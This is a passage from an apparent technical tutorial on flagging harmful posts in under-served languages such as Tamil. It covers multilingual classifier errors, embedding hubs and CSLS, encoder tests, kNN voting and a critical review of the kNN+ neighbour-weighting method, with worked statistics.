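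The classifier was mBERT, fine-tuned on the English versions. It allowed statements that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review. The researchers set these thresholds using 738 other English statements and did not change them afterwards.

| | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful statements allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless statements flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
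| All statements sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differ from the English version | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

The classifier handles Tamil worst, even though it allows the least hate in that form. It allows so little because it sends nearly two thirds of all Tamil text to human reviewers, and a platform with few Tamil reviewers would leave that queue unread. The mixed versions also produced more false alarms. For example, the classifier allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged the mixed version, "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous".

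The effect varies with the model. MetaHateBERT, which Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used without fine-tuning, flagged 2.9% of the harmless statements in English and 43.6% in the mixed text. These rates probably don't match real traffic, because a program wrote the mixed text and the filtering may have removed the messiest examples. The rewriting also changed words, grammar and spelling together, so the experiment can't show which caused the errors. But the meaning stayed nearly constant, so the experiment is good evidence that wording alone can change a model's decision.

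### Posts that cluster by language

An embedding reflects the language of a text as well as its meaning. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of cases. These embeddings came from language models not trained on sentence similarity, so an encoder like LaBSE should do better. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) compared 13 models and found that strong alignment between languages required training on translation pairs or on similarity of meaning, and that increasing model size alone did not produce it.

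This fault doesn't show up when the index is English-only, because a Tamil query has no Tamil posts to match. It appears when the team adds its own labelled Tamil posts. Suppose the team adds 400, half of them hateful. If the encoder groups texts by language, nearly every Tamil query will have its nearest neighbours among those 400, and about half of those neighbours will be hateful whether or not the query is hateful.

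*Steering beyond Language* reduces the clustering by using translations to estimate which directions in the embedding space encode language, and removing them. Even when languages are well aligned overall, the nearest neighbours can still be wrong. *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT* (2026) found that the Japanese and English descriptions of the same project lay close together but shared few nearest neighbours. This is tolerable on a map of research topics, but it can change the output of a classifier that looks only at the nearest few posts.

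### Hubs

Some indexed posts turn up as neighbours of very many unrelated queries. These hubs are a known side effect of embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. To find them, the team runs a set of queries and counts, for each indexed post x:

N_k(x) = the number of queries that have x among their k nearest posts

A post's count is the number of queries that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is k times the number of queries, divided by the number of indexed posts. With 1,000 queries, k = 10 and 20,000 indexed posts, the average is 0.5. A post with a count of 300 would be a neighbour of 30% of all queries, and if its label is "hateful", it would count towards classifying each of those queries as hateful.

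A common correction is CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling), which researchers first proposed for translating single words. It lowers the score of any post that is close to everything:

CSLS(q, x) = 2 cos(q, x) − r(q) − r(x)

Here r(q) is the average similarity of the query q to its nearest indexed posts, and r(x) is the average similarity of the post x to its nearest queries. Idris and colleagues average over ten neighbours, the usual number, but the example below averages over two. It has three Tamil queries, shown in English, and three indexed posts, the third of which is a hub. The cells show cosine similarity.

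| Query | "Throw them out of the neighbourhood" | "What a goal last night" | "Just look at this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drive those families out" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "That was a good match" | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| "See this" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| r(x) | 0.525 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

By cosine similarity, "Just look at this" is the nearest post to all three queries, so its N₁ is 3 and the other posts have an N₁ of 0. For the first query, r(q) is (0.75 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.725. The query's corrected score is 2 × 0.75 − 0.725 − 0.83 = −0.055 with the hub and 2 × 0.70 − 0.725 − 0.525 = 0.15 with the threat, so the threat now ranks first. The same calculation ranks the football post first for the second query (0.14 against −0.05) and keeps "Just look at this" first for the third, where it is the best match.

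Since r(q) is the same for every post compared with one query, only r(x) changes the order of the neighbours. To calculate r(x), the platform has to keep a sample of Tamil posts, but these don't need labels. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), CSLS helped find word translations, and *MINER* (2026) applies it to matching images with text. Neither paper tested it on harmful posts, so the team should compare results with and without it.

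### Matching translations does not mean recognising harm

An encoder could pass every check so far and still be useless for flagging harmful content, because translation training doesn't teach it to place threats against different groups close together, or to place a threat far from a sentence that condemns it. Uemura and colleagues tested encoders on matching FLORES translations and on predicting AfriHate's labels (hate, abusive or neutral) in the same nine African languages. Both tasks are scored out of 100.

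| Encoder | Matching translations | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| mmBERT-base | 1.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.0 | 48.6 |
| GritLM-7B | 46.5 | 51.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 91.4 | 51.5 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 88.1 | 55.0 |

Translation-matching scores vary enormously here, while the hate-speech scores hardly change. The tweets can be classified, since AfriHate reports an average macro F1 of 0.78 over these nine languages for the encoder it fine-tuned on its labels. The two sets of hate-speech scores may not be strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that fine-tuning on labelled examples brings out differences that a general-purpose embedding represents only weakly.

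Topic classification transfers between languages far more easily. Janeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort French sentences by topic and applied it to 199 other languages. It kept 99% of its French accuracy with OmniSONAR's embeddings and 81% with LaBSE's. A team that tests its encoder on news topics will therefore get an encouraging result but learn little about how well the encoder handles threats. If the encoder is good at topics, a classifier that uses it may well flag harmless sentences because they share a topic with harmful ones.

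An encoder can also support good moderation despite weak alignment between languages. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a moderation classifier for Singapore, compared several encoders on English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. One from OpenAI gave the best moderation results, even though it aligned Malay and Tamil with English less closely than two of the others did. A trained classifier can use whatever separates harmful from harmless posts within each language. Searching an English index with a Tamil query doesn't use those differences, so that method needs alignment, though alignment alone isn't enough.

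### Four tests before building

The team should use posts from the first batch of labelled posts for this check, and none from the test set. Choosing an encoder on the test set would make the final results look better than they are.

The first test is whether the encoder can match posts to their translations. The team has 300 Tamil posts translated into English, hides the translations among 10,000 other English comments, and counts how often a post's nearest neighbour is its own translation. A small, easy pool inflates every encoder's score, so some of the comments should be near-copies of the translations with one detail changed, such as an added "not". When Janeiro and colleagues added such sentences to FLORES, LaBSE's error rose from 10% to 36%. Real posts are better test material than formal sentences. Idris and colleagues found that retrieval on formal text correlated moderately with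 later transfer, at about 0.4 on average, but the link was weak and inconclusive for tweet sentiment. The test is more useful for ruling out an encoder than for choosing the best one.

For the second test, the team runs 1,000 unlabelled Tamil posts against the real English index and calculates N₁₀ for every indexed post. Somebody should read the twenty posts with the highest counts and check their labels, since a wrong label on one of them affects hundreds of decisions.

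The third test repeats the first with different spelling. Native speakers retype the 300 posts in Latin letters as they would write to a friend, without a spelling guide, and mix in English where they normally would. The team compares the share of translations found with the first test's share, and counts how many neighbours the two versions of each post have in common.

In the last test, the team picks two English posts for each of 100 harmful Tamil posts. One does the same kind of harm to a different group, and the other is harmless but on the same topic. For example, the team might pair a Tamil threat against a caste with an English threat against a religious group and an English comment on caste and housing. The encoder passes if it places the Tamil post closer to the English threat. The team also needs 100 harmless Tamil posts, each of which must be closer to the harmless English post,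 because an encoder that places everything near harmful posts would otherwise pass every time.

Pass marks are partly a matter of judgement. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* calls a score of 0.60 strong and anything below 0.50 a failure, but only on its own alignment measure. These are reasonable rules for the four tests.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every available encoder misses more than half of the native-script translations | Stop, because an encoder that can't find a translation is unlikely to find a merely similar post |
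| Native script passes but Latin letters fail | Convert the spelling or fine-tune on romanised text, then test again |
| A few posts supply a large share of all neighbours | Correct their labels, apply CSLS and count again |
| 60 or fewer correct out of 100, for either the harmful or the harmless posts | Stop, however well the encoder matches translations |

The figure is 60 because a coin tossed 100 times gives between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. A score in that range does not show that the encoder can tell a threat from a comment on the same subject, and a larger English index would only add more neighbours of the wrong kind. The team can still use the Tamil labels to fine-tune a classifier directly.

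## Retrieving neighbours and counting their votes

Once an encoder has passed the four tests, the team can build a working classifier without further training, because plain kNN needs only a stored list of posts, a search and a vote.

### The algorithm

1. Compute the embedding of every labelled English post.
2. Store it in the index with the post's text, original label and dataset name.
3. When a Tamil post arrives, compute its embedding with the same encoder.
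4. Calculate its cosine similarity to the indexed posts and keep the k most similar.
5. Flag the Tamil post if its flagged neighbours win the vote.

There are two common ways to count the vote. Let yᵢ be 1 if neighbour i has a flagged label and 0 if it is neutral, and let sᵢ be its similarity to the query. The sums run over the k neighbours.

Majority voting: flag if Σ yᵢ > k / 2

Similarity-weighted voting: flag if Σ sᵢ yᵢ > Σ sᵢ (1 − yᵢ)

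The first rule counts the neighbours with each label. The second adds up the neighbours' similarity scores for each label, so a close neighbour counts for more than a distant one.

The team also has to choose k. With k = 1, a single mislabelled post can decide the query's label. A large k averages out such mistakes but brings in posts that are less and less similar to the query, and if k were the size of the whole index, every query would get the index's most common label. A large k also makes the classifier miss rare kinds of harm. If only five English posts resemble a threat against a caste, they cannot form a majority of ten neighbours. Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues tried values from 3 to 20 for plain kNN in *A Neighborhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging*, the 2022 journal version of the kNN+ preprint, and found that 10 worked best on their development data.

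Step 4 can be slow, because an exact search compares the query with every indexed post. Approximate search skips most of the comparisons. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main methods in Meta's widely used search software. One groups the embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the query. With 160,000 posts in 400 equal clusters, searching the nearest ten takes 400 comparisons to pick the clusters and 4,000 inside them, instead of 160,000. The other method links each embedding to some of the others and follows the links towards the query.

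Both methods can miss a true neighbour, so the team should use Tamil queries to check how many of the ten true nearest posts the fast search returns. The queries should be in Tamil because Douze and colleagues drew their test queries from the same source as the indexed items, and Tamil posts may be positioned unusually relative to clusters of English ones. Exact search is quick enough for an index of this size and a few thousand test posts, and it removes one possible cause of error.

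### Ten neighbours of a Turkish comment

*A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* lists the ten English comments that LaBSE placed closest to a Turkish comment whose correct label is "flagged". The researchers masked the offensive words in the table.

| k | English neighbour | Similarity | Label | Flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off i do what i want | 0.88 | flagged | 1 of 1 |
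| 2 | you i do what i want | 0.84 | flagged | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | i have going to do what ever i want | 0.83 | neutral | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | u i will do as i please | 0.81 | flagged | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | off i do what i want | 0.77 | flagged | 4 of 5 |
| 6 | nah man i do wat i want | 0.75 | neutral | 4 of 6 |
| 7 | i shall go ahead and do it | 0.74 | neutral | 4 of 7 |
| 8 | whaaat whateva i do what i want | 0.72 | neutral | 4 of 8 |
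| 9 | ok i will do it | 0.69 | neutral | 4 of 9 |
| 10 | great i will do what you are saying | 0.68 | neutral | 4 of 10 |

Majority voting correctly flags the comment at k = 3 and k = 5, but labels it neutral at k = 10, the setting that worked best overall. Weighting the votes doesn't change that result, because the weights of the four flagged neighbours add up to 3.30 and those of the six neutral ones to 4.41.

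The similarities are so close together that weighting the votes by them can only break ties. They range from 0.68 to 0.88, so four votes add up to at most 3.52, while six add up to at least 4.08. Raising each similarity to the fourth power before adding would reverse the result (1.88 against 1.80), but a team that chose the exponent after seeing the answer would have no evidence that it works on other comments.

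LaBSE did its job here. Nearly all ten comments say roughly "I'll do what I want", and what separates the flagged ones is apparently the abuse, which makes up little of the meaning. Sarwar and colleagues chose this example to show the advantage of training a model to weigh the neighbours, so it illustrates a failure without showing how common the failure is. (Their introduction describes the same case as two neutral neighbours and one flagged, but the full list has two flagged among the first three.)

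### The pull of the index's balance

Only 10.2% of the English comments in this index are flagged. Suppose the encoder can't read the target language at all, so that each neighbour is in effect a random draw from the index. On average, one neighbour in ten would then be flagged. The probability of a flagged majority is:

P(6 or more of 10) = Σ C(10, j) × 0.102ʲ × 0.898¹⁰⁻ʲ for j = 6 to 10 ≈ 0.00016

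That is about 1.6 queries in 10,000. Plain kNN therefore fails quietly in a language that the encoder reads badly. It labels nearly everything neutral, there are few wrongful removals for anyone to complain about, and accuracy looks excellent because most posts are harmless. A flag rate close to zero in one language is the symptom to look for. (A flagged hub would produce the opposite symptom.)

In the Turkish example, random draws would produce four or more flagged neighbours in ten only about 1.4% of the time, so this neighbourhood is fairly strong evidence of abuse, but the majority rule discards it. The true probability is higher than 1.4% because neighbours aren't independent. The first and fifth comments look identical after masking, and near-copies tend to be retrieved together. *DETree* (2025), which uses kNN to detect text written partly by AI, found that redundant entries biased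 decisions towards the crowded parts of its index, and merged them into representative points.

Statisticians have several corrections for classes of unequal size. *Nearest Neighbor Classification Based on Imbalanced Data* (Garg, Ghosh and Sarkar, 2022) compared some of them on simulated points from two overlapping groups. The smaller group made up 10% of the training points and half of the test points.

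| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain kNN, k = 5 | 59.6% |
| Votes divided by the size of the neighbour's group | 69.7% |
| Random removal of points from the larger group | 72.4% |
| Test against the base rate | 74.2% |
| Best possible | 76.0% |

The base-rate test moves outwards from the query until it has found one member of the smaller group, then two, and so on up to five, so the number of neighbours isn't fixed in advance. Each time, it calculates the probability of finding that many so soon by chance. In the Turkish example, the fourth flagged comment is the fifth neighbour. At a base rate of 10.2%, that would happen by chance about 5 times in 10,000, so the test would strongly favour flagging.

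Removing points at random throws away information. *Under-bagging Nearest Neighbors for Imbalanced Classification* (2021) reduces this loss of information by drawing many balanced samples and combining the classifiers built on them. Another design retrieves the same number of posts for each label, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) does with the ten closest. The vote is then always tied, so the decision has to depend on how close each group is to the post being classified, or on a model that takes the examples as input.

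Garg's results make these corrections look better than they would on a platform, because half of the test points belonged to the smaller group. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.16% of tweets on Nigerian Twitter were hateful, so an index that is 10.2% flagged already overstates the share of harm. Correcting further increases false alarms. If retrieval were uninformative, the majority rule at k = 10 would flag about 160 posts in a million, and requiring only four votes would flag about 14,000. If the team divided votes by group size, one flagged neighbour would count for almost nine neutral ones, so two would be enough to flag a post, and the system would flag about 270,000. Lowering the threshold makes sense only after the team has shown that the neighbours' labels help predict whether a post is harmful.

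### Plain kNN against a trained classifier

Sarwar and colleagues tested plain kNN on Wikipedia comments in three languages. About 15% of the comments were flagged. They compared it with XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual model, which they fine-tuned on 1,500 labelled comments in Spanish or Italian, or 1,800 in Turkish. The scores are F1 out of 100.

| Method | Spanish | Italian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
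| List of abusive words | 35.8 | 40.5 | 34.0 |
| Plain kNN, majority vote | 44.7 | 48.5 | 66.0 |
| Plain kNN, weighted vote | 44.8 | 38.3 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 63.5 | 56.4 | 80.6 |
| kNN on embeddings from fine-tuned XLM-R | 32.3 | 23.8 | 48.5 |

With majority voting, plain kNN beats the word list in all three languages, but with weighted voting it falls below the list in Italian. Both versions do clearly worse than the fine-tuned model. The comparison isn't quite fair to kNN, which used the target-language labels only to choose k. A team without those labels couldn't train the fine-tuned model. The experiment doesn't include a model fine-tuned on English alone, which would be a fairer comparison.

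The drop from majority to weighted voting in Italian and Turkish is puzzling because weights as even as those in the Turkish example would change only tied votes. The paper doesn't explain it. The last row is easier to understand. The fine-tuned model's embeddings worked well for its own classifier, but XLM-R doesn't align sentences across languages, so a Spanish comment's nearest English neighbours may be almost arbitrary.

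Results were better on the set of 600 translated comments, where the fine-tuned model had only 400 training examples per language. About half of these comments are flagged.

| Test language | kNN, majority | kNN, weighted | Fine-tuned XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 77.1 | 85.4 | 75.7 |
| Croatian | 84.1 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| Albanian | 83.1 | 83.7 | 77.3 |
| Russian | 79.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 |
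| Turkish | 75.6 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| German | 70.8 | 71.7 | 82.1 |

The paper calls the second language Hungarian, but the code it gives, HR, is for Croatian. Majority voting wins in four of the six languages and weighted voting in five. This is the best evidence for plain kNN with few local labels, but it is weak. Each test set has 100 comments, so one changed decision moves the score by about a point. If the scores are for the flagged class, as seems likely, flagging every comment would score about 67, and the German result is hardly better than that.

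The set also suits the method unusually well. Its comments were translated from English Wikipedia comments, the same source as the index. If the index contains some of the originals, LaBSE only has to match a sentence to its translation, which is the task it was trained for. Posts about caste written originally in Tamil would be a much harder test, and the three-language results better indicate how the method would perform on them.

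Voting is also a crude way to use an embedding, because cosine similarity, unlike a trained classifier, can't single out the numbers that separate abuse from everything else. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on embeddings from newer encoders and reached an AUC of 0.887 for Lithuanian. They had a corpus of about 12,000 Lithuanian comments, and a Quechua project would not have one that large.

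### What speaks for the method

Plain kNN is attractive more because people can easily inspect and change it than because of its scores. In the Turkish example, a reviewer who read the ten neighbours would see at once that the neutral ones lack the abuse. However, the reviewer has to read English, and a list of neighbours explains the vote without showing whether they were apt comparisons. Sarwar and colleagues left it to a future user study to test whether such explanations help people.

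Adding examples also takes little work, which Douze and colleagues give as a reason to prefer kNN over a neural classifier when new examples keep arriving. But one addition may not be enough to change a decision. If the team adds a flagged comment very close to the Turkish one, the new comment replaces the tenth neighbour and the vote is tied at five each. A second such comment makes it six to four, and the system flags the query.

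The method can also decline to answer. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes doing this when the neighbours' labels are mixed or when even the nearest example is far away. The Turkish comment would go to a person because its neighbours split four to six. The distance rule matters more for under-served languages, because a Tamil insult unlike anything in the English index still gets ten neighbours, most of them neutral. Without that rule, the system would label the insult harmless.

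A simple distance rule is to retrieve every indexed post above a fixed similarity and abstain if there are too few. Douze and colleagues report that systems for moderating images and video typically search this way. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored case its own cutoff and sends a post to human review if no case qualifies.

The team should set the cutoff using labelled Tamil posts. A Tamil post will often be less similar to its closest English match than an English post would be, so a cutoff tuned on English could reject most Tamil queries. Abstaining helps only if someone who reads Tamil reviews the posts the classifier abstains on. Otherwise those posts stay up, as they would have with a neutral label.

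## Training a model to weigh the neighbours

Plain kNN gives ten neighbours almost equal votes, even when some of them share only a topic with the query. kNN+ replaces the vote with a trained model that compares the query with each neighbour and learns which comparisons matter. Training this model requires some labelled posts in the target language, which plain kNN does not need.

### From ten neighbours to one decision

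The system starts like plain kNN. LaBSE embeds the query, and the system finds the ten closest English comments. During training, the queries are the labelled comments in the target language. Sarwar and colleagues kept these out of the index because there were so few of them, which means that every neighbour in their main experiments is English.

A separate model, XLM-R or a variant of it, then compares the query with each neighbour. Its output for each pair is a list of numbers, called interaction features. kNN+ has two versions, which produce these features differently. The cross-encoder joins the query and the neighbour into one text and passes them through the model together:

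fⱼ = M(q, cⱼ)

Here q is the query, cⱼ is its j-th neighbour and M is the model. Joining the texts lets the model relate individual words of the Turkish query to words of the English comment, but each query requires ten passes through the model. The bi-encoder passes each text through the model separately:

fⱼ = ( M(q), M(cⱼ), |M(q) − M(cⱼ)| )

The last part is the element-wise absolute difference between the two outputs. A platform can compute M(cⱼ) once for every indexed comment and store it, so a new query needs only one pass through M.

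Training adjusts the features so that they indicate whether the two texts have the same label. An extra layer turns fⱼ into a probability that the labels agree. For the Turkish comment, which should be flagged, the correct answer is "agree" for the flagged neighbour "u i will do as i please" and "disagree" for the neutral "ok i will do it". The label-agreement loss for a pair is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

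The system still has to combine ten sets of features into one decision. It stacks them in a table H with one row per neighbour and applies self-attention, a method for learning how much weight each row should get:

a = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ Hᵀ))

r = aH

Training sets the numbers in W₁ and W₂. The expression inside the softmax gives each neighbour a score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three neighbours with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The result r is the weighted average of the rows. A final layer turns r into a probability that the query should be flagged. The classification loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label.

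Training minimises a mixture of the two losses:

L = (1 − λ) × L(agreement) + λ × L(classification)

Sarwar and colleagues found on their development data that kNN+ did well when the agreement loss had a weight of 0.7 (λ = 0.3) and did worse above that. Suppose a query has three neighbours and the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the correct agreement answers. The average agreement loss is (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.511) / 3 = 0.280. If the model gives the query's correct label a probability of 0.7, the classification loss is 0.357, and L = 0.7 × 0.280 + 0.3 × 0.357 = 0.303.

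### The neighbours' labels drop out after training

The system uses the neighbours' labels only to compute the agreement loss, which it does only during training. When it classifies a new post, it uses the text of the ten neighbours but not their labels. Relabelling an indexed comment therefore doesn't affect how the system classifies posts until the team retrains the model.

In plain kNN, a mislabelled comment casts a wrong vote every time the search retrieves it. In kNN+, the model can learn from many other pairs that a comment with this wording usually has a different label from a harmless query, whatever this comment's recorded label.

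It also makes decisions harder to explain. A reviewer can use the attention weights to find the neighbours that contributed most to r, then look up their original labels. But a neighbour can get a high weight because it contrasts with the query, so the most influential neighbour of a flagged post may be a neutral comment. Sarwar and colleagues suggest inferring the type of harm from that neighbour's original label, but they did not try it. The abstract of *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* called the method "interpretable by design" and faster on average than earlier work, but the abstract of the journal version makes neither claim.

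### Three languages with real comments

All the experiments use the 159,571 English Wikipedia comments described earlier as source data. The larger test uses Jigsaw Multilingual, a set of 8,000 Wikipedia comments written in Spanish, Italian or Turkish. Sarwar and colleagues used 1,500 comments for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing in each of Spanish and Italian, and 1,800, 600 and 600 in Turkish.

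Besides the word list and plain kNN, the baselines included fastText, which averages word embeddings, and XLM-R fine-tuned in three ways. The first used only the target-language comments. The second mixed them with the English comments, repeating the target-language ones until there were equal numbers of each. The third, sequential fine-tuning, used the English comments first and then the target-language ones.

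kNN+ had an option corresponding to sequential fine-tuning. In this extra round, each English comment served as a query with other English comments as its neighbours, and training on the target language followed. Without it, the model sees only the English comments that happen to be neighbours of a training query. The two kNN+ versions in the table include this round. The scores are F1 out of 100.

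| Method | Spanish | Italian | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R fine-tuned on the target language | 63.5 | 56.4 | 80.6 | 66.8 |
| kNN+ bi-encoder | 59.1 | 59.5 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| kNN+ cross-encoder | 61.2 | 61.1 | 85.0 | 69.1 |

The cross-encoder beats ordinary fine-tuning by 4.7 points in Italian and 4.4 in Turkish, but is 2.3 points worse in Spanish. The bi-encoder, which would take much less compute to run, has no advantage on average.

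Sarwar and colleagues checked the Spanish training data and found nothing unusual. They think the 1,500 Spanish comments may be enough on their own. Sequential fine-tuning also did worse in Spanish than training on Spanish alone, so the English comments seem to have been unhelpful there however the model used them. This fits the results of Röttger and colleagues, who found that English data made little difference in Spanish once there were 2,000 Spanish labels. But having enough labels doesn't explain why Italian, with just as many, improved.

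The team also trained one model for all three languages, using 5,000 comments for training, 1,000 for development and 2,000 for testing. With such a model, a platform doesn't have to identify the language of each post. Sequential fine-tuning scored 64.4 in this setting.

| Starting model for kNN+ | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XLM-R | 64.2 | 65.5 |
| Paraphrase-trained XLM-R | 62.8 | 63.7 |
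| Paraphrase-trained XLM-R, with the English round | 65.1 | 67.6 |

Here the bi-encoder does better than the cross-encoder. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that the bi-encoder benefits from the larger training set. If so, a team with only a few hundred Tamil labels would probably need the slower cross-encoder.

### Neighbours or a better starting model

The best results in the separate languages also relied on the paraphrase-trained model in the last table. Its developers trained XLM-R further on translations in 50 languages, using a teacher model trained on 50 million English paraphrases. As a result, it gives sentences with the same meaning similar outputs across languages, which ordinary XLM-R does not do. The fine-tuned baselines all started from ordinary XLM-R, so when kNN+ beats them, either the neighbours or the better starting model could be responsible.

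Most of the kNN+ cross-encoder's gain disappears when it and the baselines start from the same model. With ordinary XLM-R, it averages about 67.1 on Spanish, Italian and Turkish, against 66.7 for sequential fine-tuning and 66.8 for fine-tuning on the target language alone. On the translated comments, the XLM-R version scores below the strongest baseline.

That comparison is a little unfair to kNN+, because sequential fine-tuning used all the English comments and this version of kNN+ did not. A fair comparison would use kNN+ with ordinary XLM-R and the English round, but Sarwar and colleagues do not report that version. They also do not report sequential fine-tuning of the paraphrase-trained model. Either result would help separate the two explanations.

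The multilingual results suggest that the starting model does not explain everything. Paraphrase training lowered the scores there by 1.4 points for the cross-encoder and 1.8 for the bi-encoder. The bi-encoder with ordinary XLM-R beat sequential fine-tuning by 1.1 points without either extra. So neighbours may help a little by themselves, but a 1.1-point difference could easily be chance.

### What 100 test comments can show

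The other test uses the 600 English comments and their five translations, with only 100 test comments per language. Sarwar and colleagues report that kNN+ scored an average of 2.14 F1 points higher than strong baselines. The bi-encoder with the English round beat every baseline in Albanian, Russian and Turkish. In English, both versions lost to XLM-R fine-tuned on mixed data.

That gain amounts to about two changed decisions per language. To see how much chance alone could do, suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test comments right. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error, with p as the accuracy and n as the number of comments, is:

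1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.059

The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 84% and 96%. A margin of two points would take about 865 test comments.

Two classifiers are somewhat easier to compare when they are tested on the same comments, because the comparison depends only on the comments that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose one classifier gets 90 of 100 comments right and the other gets 86. They differ on ten comments, with the first right on seven and the second on three. Ten flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 34% of the time. A four-point lead on 100 comments can therefore be weak evidence even with this more sensitive test. The paper describes no test of statistical significance.

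The margin for F1 on flagged posts is often wider, since it depends on the number of harmful posts, which is much smaller than the total. For a classifier whose precision and recall are equal, a rough formula with F as the F1 score and P as the number of harmful posts in the test set is:

1.96 × √( F(1 − F)(2 − F) / (2P) )

If 15% of the 500 Italian test comments are flagged, P is 75, and an F1 of 0.61 has a margin of about 9 points either way. With 90 flagged Turkish comments and an F1 of 0.85, the margin is nearly 6 points. The multilingual test set has about 300 flagged comments, so a score of 0.65 has a margin of roughly 4 points. None of the individual languages shows a gain over ordinary fine-tuning that is large compared with these margins. Several gains in the same direction would be more convincing than one, but the small English test set and the five translated ones all come from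 the same 600 comments, so their sampling errors are partly correlated.

Training also introduces random variation, because the same model trained from different random starting points will give different scores. Later experiments with the kNN+ cross-encoder repeated each training run five times, and the standard deviations of the scores ranged from 0.7 to 3.9 points.

The journal abstract reports an improvement of up to 9.5 points for Italian, the paper's largest advertised gain, but the scores in the preprint give 8.5. If either figure is a gain over the best baseline, it can't come from the cross-encoder in the earlier table, which beats ordinary fine-tuning in Italian by less than five points. kNN+ has six variants, and the best of six on a small test set will tend to look better than it is.

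### English labels alone as a baseline

The translated comments come from *XHATE-999*, a larger collection that Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020) built to separate the effects of changing language from those of changing topic. They trained XLM-R on English abuse labels only, then tested it on all 600 comments. They also tried first pretraining the model further on up to 200,000 unlabelled sentences in the target language that contained words such as "stupid" or "racist". The table compares this zero-shot transfer with the fine-tuned model from the kNN+ experiments, which was trained on 400 labels in each language and tested on 100 of the comments.

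| Language | English labels only | English labels, after extra pretraining | 400 local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.2 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Croatian | 75.1 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Russian | 76.6 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Albanian | 77.0 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Turkish | 66.1 | 74.2 | 78.8 |

Except in Turkish, training on English labels alone worked about as well as training on 400 local labels. In Turkish, extra pretraining on unlabelled text closed much of the gap. These scores come from different test sizes and training data, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The scores still suggest that a team should run zero-shot transfer as a baseline before crediting kNN+ with an improvement. Zero-shot transfer takes little effort, and kNN+ has to beat it to justify the work of building an index.

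Translated comments may make all of these methods look better than they are. When choosing the English comments, Glavaš and colleagues replaced any that relied on knowledge too specific or too local to translate properly. Their translators then corrected machine translations and adjusted insults so that each comment stayed about as abusive as the original. Both steps make sense for comparing languages, but they remove local insults, which are the hardest case for an English index.

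### Missing controls

kNN+ doesn't force the model to use the neighbours. The model receives the whole query as input and could learn to classify it directly, and the agreement task doesn't prevent this. If nine neighbours in ten were neutral, the model could get 90% of the agreement answers right by deciding whether the query is neutral and ignoring the neighbour. In practice, neighbours of harmful queries are flagged more than one time in ten, so this shortcut is less accurate, but the model could still use it.

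A simple control would be to replace the ten nearest comments with ten random ones, in both training and testing. If F1 stayed the same, the gain would have to come from something other than the neighbours' similarity, such as the extra training signal from turning 400 labelled comments into 4,000 pairs. Sarwar and colleagues did not run this control, but a Tamil team could do so without any new labels.

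Training did change how similar the comments appear. LaBSE had placed the neutral neighbours close to the Turkish comment, but the trained bi-encoder gave them negative similarities. Reordering LaBSE's ten neighbours by the new similarities also improved plain voting for every number of neighbours tried. This is good evidence that the model learned to separate flagged from neutral comments, but it doesn't establish that the final classifier needs neighbours to use that ability.

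Sarwar and colleagues say that kNN+ can take in new English examples without retraining, which would matter to a platform, but they never add any to a trained system and measure the result.

The comments in every language come from Wikipedia, so the experiments never combine a new language with a new kind of site. A platform that used this index for social media posts would change both, and the change of site may be the harder part. Glavaš and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an English model, on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It scored 87.8 on other Wikipedia comments but only 50.4 on aggressive posts from Facebook and Twitter, also in English. The same model trained on posts from those two networks scored 77.2 on them. Part of the drop probably comes from the difference between a personal attack and aggression, but a platform that uses an index built from another site's comments is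 likely to have that mismatch as well.

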